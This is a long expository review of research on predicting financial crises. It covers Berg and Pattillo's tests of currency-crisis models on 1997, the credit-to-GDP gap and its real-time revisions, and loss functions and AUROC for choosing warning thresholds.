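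### The two models that did no better than guesswork

Frankel and Rose's model used annual data, which made it hard for Berg and Pattillo to test on 1997. The model defined a crash as a fall in the currency of at least 25% over the year that was also at least ten percentage points larger than the previous year's fall. The Asian devaluations came so late in 1997 that none of the countries met this definition, so Berg and Pattillo compared the predicted probabilities with the actual currency falls in the 13 countries for which they had data. The correlation was 0.33, which could easily be due to chance.

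They then tried to improve the model by adding trade as a share of GDP and measuring reserves against broad money. The revised model gave a probability above 25% before 38 of 60 past crashes, compared with 26 for the original. For 1997, however, the correlation fell to 0.12. Neither model's correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the decline proves little by itself, but the better fit to past crises did not carry over to 1997.

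Sachs, Tornell and Velasco had a more detailed theory. They argued that an overvalued currency and a lending boom, which they took as a sign of weak banks, lead to a severe attack only if reserves are low and the economy is otherwise weak. For each country *i*, they estimated

$$\text{IND}_i = \beta_1 + \beta_2 R_i + \beta_3 L_i + \beta_4 R_i D^{r}_i + \beta_5 L_i D^{r}_i + \beta_6 R_i D^{w}_i + \beta_7 L_i D^{w}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

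IND is the severity of the crisis, *R* is the change in the real exchange rate over the preceding years and *L* is the growth of lending. *D*ʳ is 1 for countries with low reserves and 0 for the others, *D*ʷ is defined the same way for weak economies, and *ε* is the part of IND that the equation does not explain. The equation explained 69% of the variation in 1995, but it had seven coefficients, estimated from only 20 countries.

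The equation was sensitive to small changes. When Berg and Pattillo used revised data and added three countries, the share of the variation it explained fell to 44%, and several coefficients changed substantially. For 1997, its most successful version explained 5% of the variation in the countries' ranking. Even when they re-estimated the equation on the 1997 crises, it fitted them somewhat less well than the signals model had forecast them in advance.

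Berg and Pattillo answer the question in their title, *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, with "yes, but not very well". They compared the signals model only with pure guesswork, so its better results do not show that it was better than an informed analyst. They found few stronger benchmarks, though. They cite the rating agencies' failure and a study by Goldfajn and Valdés in which currency traders' exchange rate expectations did not help predict crises.

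### Indicators that worked in one study and failed in another

The signals model was the best of the three, but its list of useful indicators was unstable. The table below gives each indicator's noise-to-signal ratio for currency crises in four calculations. It omits three indicators that were already uninformative in the original paper. The original figures and the two columns after them come from Berg and Pattillo, and the last column comes from Reinhart and colleagues.

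| Indicator | Original paper, 20 countries | Same 20 countries, repeated | 23 emerging economies | 25 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Exports | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Broad money / reserves | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Excess money | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Reserves | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Domestic credit / GDP | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
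| Real interest rate | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Money multiplier | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.59 |
| Terms of trade | 0.77 | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Output | 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| Stock prices | 0.47 | 1.81 | 1.59 | 0.46 |
| Real interest rate gap with abroad | 0.77 | 1.97 | 1.34 | 1.00 |

Seven indicators have a ratio below 1 in every column, and the real exchange rate is the best in all four. Stock prices are the most striking failure. At a ratio of 0.46, a signal from falling share prices more than doubles the odds of a currency crisis, but at 1.59 it cuts them by more than a third. Output, the terms of trade and the interest rate gap also stopped being informative when Berg and Pattillo repeated the calculation on the original 20 countries. On their 23 emerging economies, the terms of trade became barely informative again, while the money multiplier, still informative on the original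 20, stopped being so.

The choice of countries can't be the main reason for the disagreement over stock prices, because the ratio was even worse on the original 20 countries. Berg and Pattillo give several other possible reasons. They applied the original crisis definition but could not match 14 of the original 76 crisis dates. The IMF had since revised its statistics, and they found that seemingly small revisions could strongly affect the results. The two teams had also removed errors from the data in different ways, and Berg and Pattillo had share prices for only 47 crises, compared with 53 in the original.

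Reinhart and colleagues' figures are much closer to the original ones, but Kaminsky and Reinhart worked on both studies, so the agreement may partly reflect shared data and crisis dates. A separate team's failure to reproduce a result is more informative here than the same researchers' success. Someone choosing indicators in 1997 would have had good reason to trust those at the top of the published list, but could not have known which of the others would hold up.

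### Searching for a fit, and reacting to a warning

Researchers who try many variables on few crises should expect an unstable list, and Berg and Pattillo give an example of how the results of such a search can look like a forecast. In 1998, Tornell published a revised version of the model he had built with Sachs and Velasco. He estimated it on the crises of 1994–95 and used it to "forecast" 1997, with good results. The estimates used only the earlier data, but Tornell had made several apparently small changes to the model after 1997, and without them the forecast would have failed. When Bussière and Mulder tried the new version on the crises of 1998, it performed poorly.

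Berg and Pattillo write that "we can be confident that future papers will predict past crises," and conclude that a test is tough enough only if it uses crises that happened after the model was designed. Holding back part of the data doesn't help if the designer already knows what happened in it.

None of the three models had used the ratio of short-term foreign debt to reserves. It became popular because many economists blamed the Asian crisis on foreign lenders suddenly refusing to renew short-term loans. *The Challenges of Predicting Economic Crises* (Berg and Pattillo, 2000) describes a five-variable model that included this ratio and gave relatively high warnings for South Korea, Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. The ratio was the key variable for South Korea and Indonesia. The model is a reasonable account of what went wrong in those two countries, but it is not evidence that anyone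 could have used it to foresee the crisis.

Searching for a model that fits past crises can make a poor one look good. Even a sound model may predict less accurately once it is public and people act on its signals. Berg and Pattillo expect policymakers to respond mostly to the indicators that were obvious in the last crisis, which makes those indicators less useful for predicting the next one. Markets can have the opposite effect, because if traders all watch one figure, a bad reading may make them sell and set off a crisis that would not otherwise have happened.

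These reactions bias a model's record in opposite directions. Prevention makes correct signals look like false alarms, and panic makes false alarms look like successes. Neither Berg and Pattillo nor the later studies of currency crises discussed here measured the size of either effect, so the argument is a reason to keep testing a published model but not evidence that any particular model has stopped working.

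### What forecasters could see at the time

Berg and Pattillo's test still did not fully reconstruct the data available in late 1996, because they used figures that statisticians had since revised. Trends estimated with later data can also mislead. In an example from Osband and Van Rijckeghem, a common method makes most Southeast Asian economies appear to have been overheating before 1997, but the slump after the crisis had pulled the estimated trend down. The same problem later arose with the credit gap.

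In *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data*, Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2017) measured how much accuracy a model loses without revised data. They set thresholds using data from 1990 to 2009 for four Latin American and four Central and Eastern European countries, then tried to predict crises in the following years. They made each prediction twice, once with the figures as they stood in June 2015 and once with early estimates, which were forecasts published around the start of the year they covered. The early and later figures can differ greatly. In one series the paper uses as an example, the estimate for 2012 began at 4.5, fell to 0.2 a year later and ended at −6.9.

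Their main indicator was import cover, the number of months of imports a country's reserves could pay for. A fall in it is a warning sign. The results below are for the more sensitive of their two thresholds.

| | Figures as of June 2015 | Early estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Crises with a signal | 6 | 4 |
| Missed crises | 0 | 2 |
| False alarms | 19 | 17 |
| Correct silences | 7 | 9 |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.73 | 0.98 |
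| Precision | 24% | 19% |

The base rate was six out of 32, or 19%, so a signal based on the early estimates did not help predict a crisis. At the stricter threshold, the revised figures flagged two of the six crises and the early estimates flagged none. A logit model, which is similar to a probit model, also predicted worse with early estimates.

With only six crises, the size of the loss is very uncertain. Because the early estimates were forecasts, the comparison also mixes forecasting errors with revisions to published statistics. But Boonman and colleagues cite two older studies with similar findings. Gunther and Moore found that a model of banking crises did better on revised data than on the first published figures. Reagle and Salvatore found that revisions significantly changed a model of the Asian crisis estimated on 54 emerging economies. Berg and Pattillo's modest result for 1997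 may therefore somewhat overstate the signals model's performance.

A forecaster can avoid all these problems by issuing predictions and waiting to see whether they come true. From 1999, IMF staff tracked several currency crisis models in real time. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005) call the results mixed in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*. One of the two long-horizon models did better than guesswork and the alternatives available at the time, including expert opinion such as credit ratings and private analysts' scores of currency risk. The results for the other were inconclusive. Two short-horizon models from the private sector generally performed poorly.

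Deutsche Bank's Alarm Clock model shows that such short-horizon models can produce many false alarms. It estimated the chance that a currency would fall by 10% or more in the following month. Peter Garber of Deutsche Bank presented its record since January 2000 at an IMF forum in November 2001. Over about 20 months and in up to 19 countries, the model gave 48 signals, but only six such falls occurred, so at most 12.5% of the signals were correct.

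Much of this is because a model that has to predict the exact month is predicting a much rarer event. Falls of that size occurred in only 1.6% of the country-months, whereas 27% of the months in Berg and Pattillo's test were in the two years before a crisis.

Garber nevertheless considered the model's performance reasonably good. The bank had chosen the threshold that maximised trading profit on past data, which for falls of 10% was a probability of only about 2%. Live profits were roughly the same size as those on past data. A false alarm usually costs a trader only the extra interest the currency would have paid, while a missed crash can cost a quarter of the investment in a month. A finance ministry that raised interest rates or cut spending in response to 42 false alarms would find its record much harder to defend.

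## 2002–2025: the credit-to-GDP gap and its measurement in real time

The models tested against the Asian crisis were mostly designed to predict currency crises. For banking crises, the best-known indicator today is the credit gap, the ratio of private credit to GDP minus its long-run trend. But in Reinhart and colleagues' tables from 2000, domestic credit relative to GDP ranked only 11th of 15 monthly indicators for banking crises, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.89.

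Two years later, Borio and Lowe of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) argued that credit was one of the best warning signs available. They used much the same signals approach but measured credit differently.

### Why they measured the level of credit

Earlier researchers had mostly tested whether a year of fast lending made a crisis more likely, and found that it did. But their results gave regulators little idea of how fast was too fast, or of what happened when fast lending went on for years. Borio and Lowe thought that the danger built up slowly. In a long boom, households and companies borrow more and more while asset prices rise, and confidence in the boom encourages further lending. When prices fall, the accumulated debt determines how many borrowers can't repay. The timing of the fall is unpredictable, but a fall becomes more likely the longer the boom lasts.

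A single year's credit growth is a poor measure of accumulated debt. If a country's credit-to-GDP ratio rises three percentage points a year faster than it used to, no single year looks alarming, but after five years the ratio is 15 points above its old path. Borio and Lowe therefore measured how far the ratio stood above its trend. Either one year of very fast lending or several years of moderately fast lending can make this gap large.

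They tested the idea on annual data for 34 countries, which had 38 banking crises between 1970 and 1999. The table below compares the credit gap with yearly credit growth after inflation. For growth, it uses the threshold that caught the share of crises closest to the credit gap's.

| Warning window | Gap above 4 points: crises caught | Noise-to-signal ratio | Growth threshold | Crises caught | Noise-to-signal ratio |
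|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 79% | 0.24 | 8% | 74% | 0.47 |
| 2 years | 79% | 0.21 | 10% | 79% | 0.31 |
| 3 years | 79% | 0.20 | 13% | 79% | 0.20 |

With a one-year window, the gap was about half as noisy as credit growth. With a three-year window, credit growth did just as well if the threshold was set as high as 13% a year. Borio and Lowe concluded that the gap was clearly the better indicator, but their figures support this only for the shorter windows. The gap probably does better in those windows because lending often slows before a crisis while the debt remains. The one-year results look a little better than they should, because a signal in the crisis year itself counted as correct, even though annual data can't show whether the signal or the crisis came first.

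The gap performed even better when combined with share prices. When Borio and Lowe also required share prices to be at least 40% above trend, false alarms at the one-year horizon fell by almost three-quarters, but the rule missed more crises.

Credit may have ranked 11th in one study and first in another because the studies measured it differently. Reinhart and colleagues used the change in the credit-to-GDP ratio over 12 months, so they would have missed a slow build-up. They also set each threshold at a percentile of the country's own history. Borio and Lowe tried percentile thresholds for credit growth and found them noisier than a single growth rate applied to every country. A percentile threshold can give false alarms in a country where lending has always grown moderately, because even its fastest year may be harmless.

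Reinhart and colleagues studied many emerging economies, while Borio and Lowe deliberately chose richer countries with developed financial systems. In *Optimizing Credit Gaps for Predicting Financial Crises*, Beltran, Jahan-Parvar and Paine (2021) found that credit gaps predicted crises well in advanced economies but much less well in emerging ones. The period probably matters less, since the two earlier studies both mainly cover crises from the 1970s to the 1990s. Their warning windows also differed. The banking results of 2000 counted signals from a year before a crisis began to a year after, whereas Borio and Lowe looked up to three years ahead.

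The fall from 0.89 to about 0.20 overstates how much better the credit gap is, because Borio and Lowe used an easier test. They counted crises with at least one signal, whereas Reinhart and colleagues counted pre-crisis months with a signal.

### The trend and its smoothing parameter

To calculate the gap, a statistician needs a trend, and economists disagree about how to draw one. Borio and Lowe used the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard tool for separating the long-run path of a series from its ups and downs. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, give its formula. If *c* is the credit ratio and *μ* the trend, the filter chooses the values of *μ* that make this sum as small as possible:

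$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c_t-\mu_t)^2+\lambda\sum_{t=2}^{T-1}\big[(\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t)-(\mu_t-\mu_{t-1})\big]^2$$

The first part of the sum grows as the trend moves away from the actual ratio, and the second part grows whenever the trend changes slope. The smoothing parameter *λ* sets the weight of the second part relative to the first. If *λ* were zero, the trend would follow the ratio exactly and the gap would always be zero. As *λ* approaches infinity, the trend becomes a straight line.

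For quarterly output data, economists usually set *λ* at 1,600, which suits business cycles of around seven and a half years. For longer cycles, they multiply 1,600 by the fourth power of the ratio of the longer cycle's length to the business cycle's. If credit cycles are four times as long as business cycles, *λ* should be 4⁴ × 1,600 = 409,600, which the BIS researchers rounded to 400,000. *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?* (Drehmann and Yetman, 2021) justifies this choice on the grounds that credit cycles are on average about four times as long as business cycles and that crises tend to occur every 20 to 25 years. The same rule converts between annual and quarterly data, so a *λ* of 1,600 on annual data is nearly equivalent to 400,000 on quarterly data.

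The filter is one-sided, which means that the trend for any date uses only figures up to that date.

Suppose that an invented country's credit ratio is 100%, 104%, 108% and 112% of GDP in its first four years and then jumps to 128% in the fifth. (A real calculation would need at least ten years of data.) With such strong smoothing and so few years, the filter produces almost exactly the straight line that best fits the five figures. That line is at 110.4 in the third year and rises by 6.4 a year, so the trend in the fifth year is

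$$110.4 + 2\times 6.4 = 123.2$$

The credit-to-GDP ratio is 128% and its trend is 123.2%, so the gap is 4.8 percentage points, enough for a signal at a threshold of 4. If the ratio had kept rising by four points a year, it would be 116%, 12 points lower. The gap is much smaller than 12 points because the jump in the ratio has already raised the trend.

### The test of 2008

In *Assessing the risk of banking crises – revisited*, Borio and Drehmann (2009) tested the BIS indicators on the global financial crisis, which had played no part in the indicators' design. They set thresholds using 13 crises in 18 industrial countries between 1980 and 2003, then checked which countries had signals between 2004 and 2008.

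Kaminsky and her co-authors chose thresholds by minimising the noise-to-signal ratio alone. Borio and Drehmann show that this method can miss most crises. For an indicator that combined credit with property and share prices, the ratio was lowest, at zero, with a credit gap threshold of 22 to 24 points, which gave no false alarms but caught only one of the 13 crises. Borio and Drehmann preferred to minimise the ratio among thresholds that caught at least a set share of crises. When that share was two-thirds, the same indicator caught nine of the 13 with a ratio of 0.06, and raising the share to three-quarters increased the catch to ten with hardly any change in the ratio.

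The rule selects the highest threshold that still catches the required number of crises, so the chosen value is always close to missing one more. With only 13 crises, each miss lowers the share caught by 7.7 percentage points. Borio and Drehmann therefore advise policymakers to look at broad ranges and not to give the exact threshold much weight.

The results for 2004–2008 depend on which asset prices are combined with the credit gap. The original 2002 version, which used share prices, gave no warning of the crisis. A version that added property prices gave a signal for several of the countries in distress, including the United States. Borio and Drehmann call the indicators fairly successful.

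Berg and Pattillo count only crises that happen after a model is designed as a tough test, and by that standard the verdict should be harsher. The version that existed before the crisis failed, and Borio and Drehmann added property prices when everyone already knew that the crisis had started in housing. But the 2002 studies had described property prices as important and left them out only for lack of data. The newer version's success is therefore stronger evidence than if Borio and Drehmann had found the variable by searching after the crisis, but weaker than a forecast published in 2006 would have been.

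Both versions also missed crises in which banks lost money on foreign assets even though their home country had no credit or property boom. A domestic credit gap can't detect this risk. Borio and Drehmann tried to account for it with data on banks' foreign lending, but they say this did not fully solve the problem.

In 2011, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis again minimised the noise-to-signal ratio subject to catching a minimum share of crises and, according to Drehmann and Yetman, found that the gap forecast crises best with a smoothing parameter of 400,000. Research by the same group identified the gap as the best single early warning indicator among those compared. By then, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, had made the gap a guide for the countercyclical capital buffer.

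Beltran and colleagues repeated the 2008 test in a stricter form. They set thresholds and smoothing parameters for advanced economies using data up to 2004, then applied them to the crises of 2007 and 2008. Credit gaps still worked well, but the best way to estimate the trend depended on how a policymaker weighed missed crises against false alarms. The Hodrick–Prescott filter did best when the two mattered about equally. A moving average did better when missed crises mattered more, and a simple growth rate did better when false alarms mattered more.

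Drehmann and Yetman tested the gap on a longer record, covering 41 economies and 27 crises, with forecasts starting in 1985. At a threshold of 6 points, the gap gave a signal in 66% of the quarters in the three years before a crisis and a false signal in 29% of calm quarters. The resulting noise-to-signal ratio of 0.44 is about twice the 2002 figure, at least partly because Drehmann and Yetman counted quarters, whereas Borio and Lowe counted crises.

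Drehmann and Yetman's error rate of around 30% is the share of all calls that were wrong, including quarters without a signal, though they describe it as a share of signals. The share of actual signals that are false is likely to be much higher. If one quarter in ten preceded a crisis, a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.44 would mean that only about 20% of signals were correct. Drehmann and Yetman also excluded crises that came from abroad, such as Switzerland's in 2008. This is reasonable for a study of domestic credit booms, but a regulator can't know beforehand where the next crisis will begin.

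### A trend that changes afterwards

In the invented country, the credit ratio rises again in the sixth year, from 128% to 144%. Including this figure makes the best-fitting line steeper and raises its fifth-year value to 128.7%. The fifth-year gap, which the regulator first calculated as 4.8 points, becomes −0.7 points, even though the data for the first five years have not changed.

Edge and Meisenzahl, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, measured how much estimates of the US gap change as later data are added. For each quarter from 1980 to 2010, they compared the gap calculated from data up to that quarter with the gap calculated from the whole series. With a smoothing parameter of 400,000, the revisions ranged from −10.0 to +5.9 percentage points. The standard deviation of the revisions was 4.7 points, about three-quarters of the final gap's standard deviation of 6.4 points. In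 27% of quarters, credit was above trend by one estimate and below it by the other.

They also checked how much of the revision to the gap came from corrections to the official statistics. The Federal Reserve's old credit figures were available in electronic form from 1995, so they could rebuild the gap as it would have looked at the time. The revisions were nearly the same size with the old figures as with the corrected ones. Almost all of the problem came from estimating a trend at the end of a series, where the filter has no later observations to use. More accurate statistics would therefore do little to solve it.

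The errors were mostly false alarms. Edge and Meisenzahl assumed a regulator would act whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its past values. Only 40% of the quarters that met this test at the time still met it once later data were in. The regulator would have acted in 91% of the quarters that met it with hindsight. The false alarms cluster around 1999 to 2003, and two of the three dates Edge and Meisenzahl examine closely, late 2001 and mid-2003, fell in or soon after a downturn. They estimate that if regulators had demanded two percentage points more capital in mid-2003, banks might have cut the most affected kinds of lending by up to 8.9%, the top of a wide range. They expect only a modest effect on interest rates.

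Edge and Meisenzahl judge these signals false because they treat the final estimate of the gap as the truth. American lending grew rapidly between 2003 and 2007, which raised the trend and made the 2003 credit level look normal in retrospect. A banking crisis followed. The mid-2003 signal came a little over four years before it, too early for a three-year window but within the five years that Drehmann and Juselius allow. The 1999 and 2001 signals were too early by either standard. The revisions prove that the first estimate of the gap is a poor guide to the final one, but they don't establish how well the first estimate predicts crises.

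Regulators still have reason to dislike revisions. Banks get a year to raise their capital, but in Edge and Meisenzahl's data only 62% of the quarters that indicated a need for action still did so a year later. The original case for the measure could therefore disappear before banks had finished complying.

A straight-line trend had much smaller revisions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. But tests suggest that the American credit ratio does not return to any fixed line, and in that case a straight-line trend produces false cycles. Edge and Meisenzahl therefore warn against choosing it only because its revisions are small.

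Karagedikli and Rummel (2020), in *Weighing up the Credit-to-GDP gap*, found that the trend draws on up to ten years of past data, so lending from before a crisis continues to influence it for about a decade. If that lending was excessive, the trend will stay too high for years, and the gap may fail to signal a new boom.

### Hamilton's objection and the reply

The econometrician James Hamilton made three objections to the filter in his 2018 paper *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, which Drehmann and Yetman summarise. First, the filter creates patterns that are not in the original data, so a series that wanders at random can appear to have regular cycles. Second, it behaves differently at the ends of a series than in the middle, which causes the revisions that Edge and Meisenzahl measured. Third, economists choose *λ* by convention, although the filter's statistical theory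 requires them to calculate it from the data, as the variance of the short-run movements divided by the variance of the changes in the trend's slope.

Hamilton proposed a regression in its place. For quarterly credit data, he suggested predicting the ratio from its values about five years earlier:

$$c_{t+20}=\beta_0+\beta_1c_t+\beta_2c_{t-1}+\beta_3c_{t-2}+\beta_4c_{t-3}+v_{t+20}$$

The gap is *v*, the part of the current credit-to-GDP ratio that its earlier values do not predict. The method needs no smoothing parameter, but the user must still choose how far back to look.

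Drehmann and Yetman accept the criticisms but argue that no theory defines excessive credit, so every gap is only an indicator, and the sensible way to choose between indicators is by how well they predict crises. The first version of their paper, from 2018, was titled *Why You Should Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter — At Least to Generate Credit Gaps*, a direct reply to Hamilton's title. In that version, the filter consistently beat Hamilton's method.

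The 2021 version is less one-sided. It reports that the regression did poorly in real time when estimated separately for each country, and that it too had an end-of-sample problem. During the American boom of the early 2000s, the estimated coefficients rose along with credit, so the regression predicted the high ratios and the gap stayed small. Requiring the coefficients from *β*₁ onwards to be the same in every country largely removed the problem. One country's boom then has little effect on the estimates, and each country's estimates also draw on other countries' experience of crises.

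With this change, Hamilton's method did slightly better than the Hodrick–Prescott gap, with an AUROC (the chance that an indicator is higher before a crisis than in a calm period) of 0.80 compared with 0.77. The difference was statistically significant for the years after 2000 but not for the whole period. Drehmann and Yetman had picked the best of 60 versions of the regression, which might have inflated its AUROC, but Hamilton's original choice of lags did nearly as well.

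For a regulator, the gain is tiny. Either gap would give the wrong signal for about three years out of ten, and the better one would give the correct signal in one additional quarter per decade. Even the five-year change in the credit ratio, which needs no trend, had an average AUROC within 0.04 of the best. Measuring credit over several years matters much more than the method used to do so, which fits Borio and Lowe's original argument.

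Hamilton did not accept the reply, and in 2020 he and Leff argued that the filter is inadequate even for credit gaps, as Beltran and colleagues note.

### A hundred and fifty years of crises

The smoothing parameter of 400,000 was based on less than 30 years of data. In *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, Kauko and Tölö (2020) point out that with such a high value, a trend for 1990 estimated from data that begin in 1980 is almost a straight line, so the early part of a short sample provides little evidence of whether the value is right. One event also dominates recent samples. Half of the 24 crises since the Second World War in their data broke out in 2007 or 2008, and they regard these as national versions of the same crisis.

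They therefore used annual bank lending for up to 17 countries, in many cases from 1870 to 2016, and tried a great many smoothing parameters. They mostly left out Germany and Japan, where extreme inflation had wiped out old debts. The best value for the whole period was equivalent to about 26,000 on quarterly data, less than a tenth of the standard value. It implies that credit cycles are about twice as long as business cycles, rather than four times as long, as the standard value implies. For crises after 1980 alone, the best value was about 230,000, much closer to the standard.

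The lower value improved the forecasts only a little over the whole period. The AUROC was 0.633 with the best smoothing and 0.612 with the standard smoothing, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). For crises between 1960 and 1990, the improvement was larger, from 0.74 to 0.79, and statistically significant. When Kauko and Tölö put both gaps into one regression covering the whole period, the gap with less smoothing helped to predict crises, and the standard gap added nothing significant.

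Kauko and Tölö's results cast more doubt on the credit gap itself than on its smoothing parameter. Before the Second World War, even the best version had an AUROC of only about 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The gap's good reputation therefore rests mainly on the past half-century, and largely on the 2008 crisis. Kauko and Tölö suggest that how much credit is excessive changes with regulation and the financial system. They advise regulators to compare several smoothing parameters, and researchers to include countries that had other crises but avoided the one in 2008.

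### New gaps since 2021

Recent work has mostly tried to repair the filter. Alessandri, Bologna and Galardo (2021), in *Financial crises, macroprudential policy and the reliability of credit-to-GDP gaps*, examined 26 countries between 1971 and 2018. They found that the one-sided filter's errors are serious and widespread but easy to reduce. The errors persist over time, so a regulator can use recent ones to partly correct the current estimate.

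Another approach is to give the filter forecasts in place of the later observations it lacks. The predicted credit ratios for the coming quarters are added to the series before the trend is estimated, so the current quarter is no longer at the end. In *Forecast-based credit-to-GDP gaps for macroprudential policy*, Boum Galiana and Bouvatier (2025) study this forecast-augmented gap, which had already interested some bank supervisors, and propose a new measure, the predicted gap. They make the forecasts with singular spectrum analysis, which splits a series into components such as trends and cycles and projects them forward.

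Both measures were effective at predicting the first stages of a credit boom, and this earlier notice would help a regulator who needs a year or more to act. But many booms end without a crisis, so predicting a boom is easier than predicting a crisis. The accuracy of the forecasts also varied by country and with conditions in the credit market. A forecast that extends a boom would raise the estimated trend and could hide the danger, much as the sixth year's figure did in the invented country.

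In *Measuring the credit gap*, Kishor and Nguyen (2025) calculate the gap by several methods and average the results, giving more weight to the methods that have forecast better out of sample. They reason that if credit is above its trend, the ratio should later tend to fall back, so a good gap should help to predict changes in the ratio. For the United Kingdom and the United States, the combined gap predicted these changes better than the individual gaps did, including the BIS's. The weights depend on how well each method forecasts credit, not crises. This helps because crises are rare, while credit data provide a new observation every quarter, but a gap that predicts credit well may still predict crises no better than the BIS gap.

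Economists are still revising the filter for particular uses. *Measuring Credit Gaps* (2026), from the Eurasian Fund for Stabilization and Development (EFSD), adapts it to the credit cycles of emerging markets, where Beltran and colleagues had found that the gap performed worst.

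## 2008–2025: choosing indicators and thresholds after the global crisis

After 2008, economists needed a better way to score early warning models. Kaminsky and her co-authors had chosen thresholds by minimising the noise-to-signal ratio, but Borio and Drehmann had shown that this can produce a rule that misses most crises. Berg and Pattillo's test on the Asian crisis shows the same problem. At the 25% cut-off, the signals model gave 31 good signals and 52 false alarms, a ratio of 0.61. At the 50% cut-off, it gave five good signals and one false alarm, a ratio of 0.07. By this measure the second rule is eight times as good, but it gave no signal in 117 of the 122 months that preceded a crisis.

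Dividing the false-alarm rate by the hit rate can give an excellent rule and a nearly worthless one the same score. A rule with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 6% has a ratio of 0.1, and so does a rule with a hit rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

### The policymaker's loss

In 2011 Alessi and Detken proposed scoring a rule by what its errors cost the person who uses it. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, describe this as the current standard for choosing thresholds. The miss rate is the share of pre-crisis periods without a signal, or one minus the hit rate. The policymaker's loss is

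$$L = \theta\times\text{miss rate} + (1-\theta)\times\text{false-alarm rate}$$

The weight *θ* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for someone who minds misses more. A policymaker with no model can still choose between never acting, which gives a loss of *θ*, and always acting, which gives a loss of 1 − *θ*. A rule is worth having only if it does better than the cheaper of the two:

$$\text{usefulness} = \min(\theta,\,1-\theta) - L$$

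Dividing usefulness by min(*θ*, 1 − *θ*) gives relative usefulness, which is 1 for a perfect rule, 0 for one that does only as well as ignoring the indicators, and negative for one that does worse.

Applied to Berg and Pattillo's counts, the formula gives these results:

| | 25% cut-off | 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 25% | 4% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 0.3% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.61 | 0.07 |
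| Usefulness at *θ* = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Usefulness at *θ* = 0.3 | −0.03 | 0.01 |

The 25% cut-off is better at *θ* = 0.5, though it achieves only a tenth of what a perfect rule would, and at *θ* = 0.3 it is worse than having no model. Both rows use the same forecasts, so the choice between the rules depends entirely on how bad the user considers a miss relative to a false alarm. Lowering the cut-off from 50% to 25% catches 26 more pre-crisis months but adds 51 false alarms, so it makes sense only if missing a pre-crisis month is at least twice as bad as a false alarm.

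The 25% cut-off is useful only to people whose *θ* lies between about 0.38 and 0.53. People with a higher *θ* are so averse to misses that they would do better to act all the time than to rely on a rule that misses three-quarters of the dangerous months.

Equal weights in this formula do not mean equal costs per month. The miss rate is a share of 122 months and the false-alarm rate a share of 338, so at *θ* = 0.5 one missed month counts as much as 2.8 false alarms. Sarlin suggested in 2013 that the formula should include the base rate explicitly. Behn, Detken and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting vulnerabilities in the EU banking sector*, use his version, in which *b* is the base rate and *μ* the weight on misses:

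$$L = \mu\, b\times\text{miss rate} + (1-\mu)(1-b)\times\text{false-alarm rate}$$

About 10% of the quarters in their data fell in the warning window. They set *μ* at 0.9, which they defend as reasonable given the cost of the 2008 crisis, and point out that this is equivalent to setting *θ* at 0.5 in the older formula. At a base rate of 10%, this apparently neutral *θ* therefore gives one missed quarter the same weight as nine false alarms. At a base rate of 1%, it would give one missed quarter the same weight as 99.

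With misses weighted this heavily, the best threshold can be very low. Behn and colleagues found that the rule minimising this loss gave a signal whenever a country's credit gap was above the 40th percentile of its own history, which is about three out of every five quarters. A regulator who used this rule as a trigger would have banks holding extra capital more often than not. Minimising the noise-to-signal ratio instead can produce a rule that almost never gives a signal.

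### What the AUROC measures and what it hides

Researchers who don't want to choose a *θ* often report the AUROC. They plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. Both rates rise from zero to 100% as the threshold falls. A good indicator's hit rate rises much faster at first, so the curve bulges upwards and the area is close to 1. If the indicator is useless, both rates rise together and the area is 0.5. The AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen pre-crisis period has a higher reading than a randomly chosen calm one.

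The AUROC depends only on the order of the readings. If a model divided all its crisis probabilities by ten, its AUROC would stay the same, but a minister who took the probabilities literally would be badly misled. *Predicting Fiscal Crises* (Hellwig 2021) compares two naive forecasts for advanced and emerging economies. One uses how often each country entered a crisis in the past, and the other uses the average frequency for all countries. The country frequencies had the higher AUROC, 0.75 compared with 0.36. But they did worse on a score that heavily punishes confident mistakes (−0.48 compared with −0.35, where 0 is perfect), because countries with no past crises sometimes had one.

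A model can also achieve a good AUROC by distinguishing crisis-prone countries from others, even if it cannot predict when crises will happen. A country's past crisis frequency changes little from year to year, so the AUROC of 0.75 mostly reflects lasting differences between countries. Past frequency is therefore almost useless for judging whether this year is more dangerous than last year.

Drehmann and Juselius address the timing problem by measuring an indicator's AUROC at different times before a crisis. The indicator must work early enough for policymakers to act, and its AUROC should not fall as the crisis approaches, a requirement they call stability. If a signal fades halfway through the boom, policymakers could conclude that the danger has passed.

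### Did any indicators predict 2008?

Rose and Spiegel published the best-known negative result in 2009. They compared 107 countries and could not explain which ones the crisis hit using most of its commonly cited causes. They concluded that early warning systems deserve scepticism, since they must predict when a crisis will come as well as where. Christofides and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2016, and Hellwig cites them as evidence that the systems in use before the global crisis failed to predict it. But Frankel and Saravelos argued in 2010 that early warning models had performed well on the crisis.

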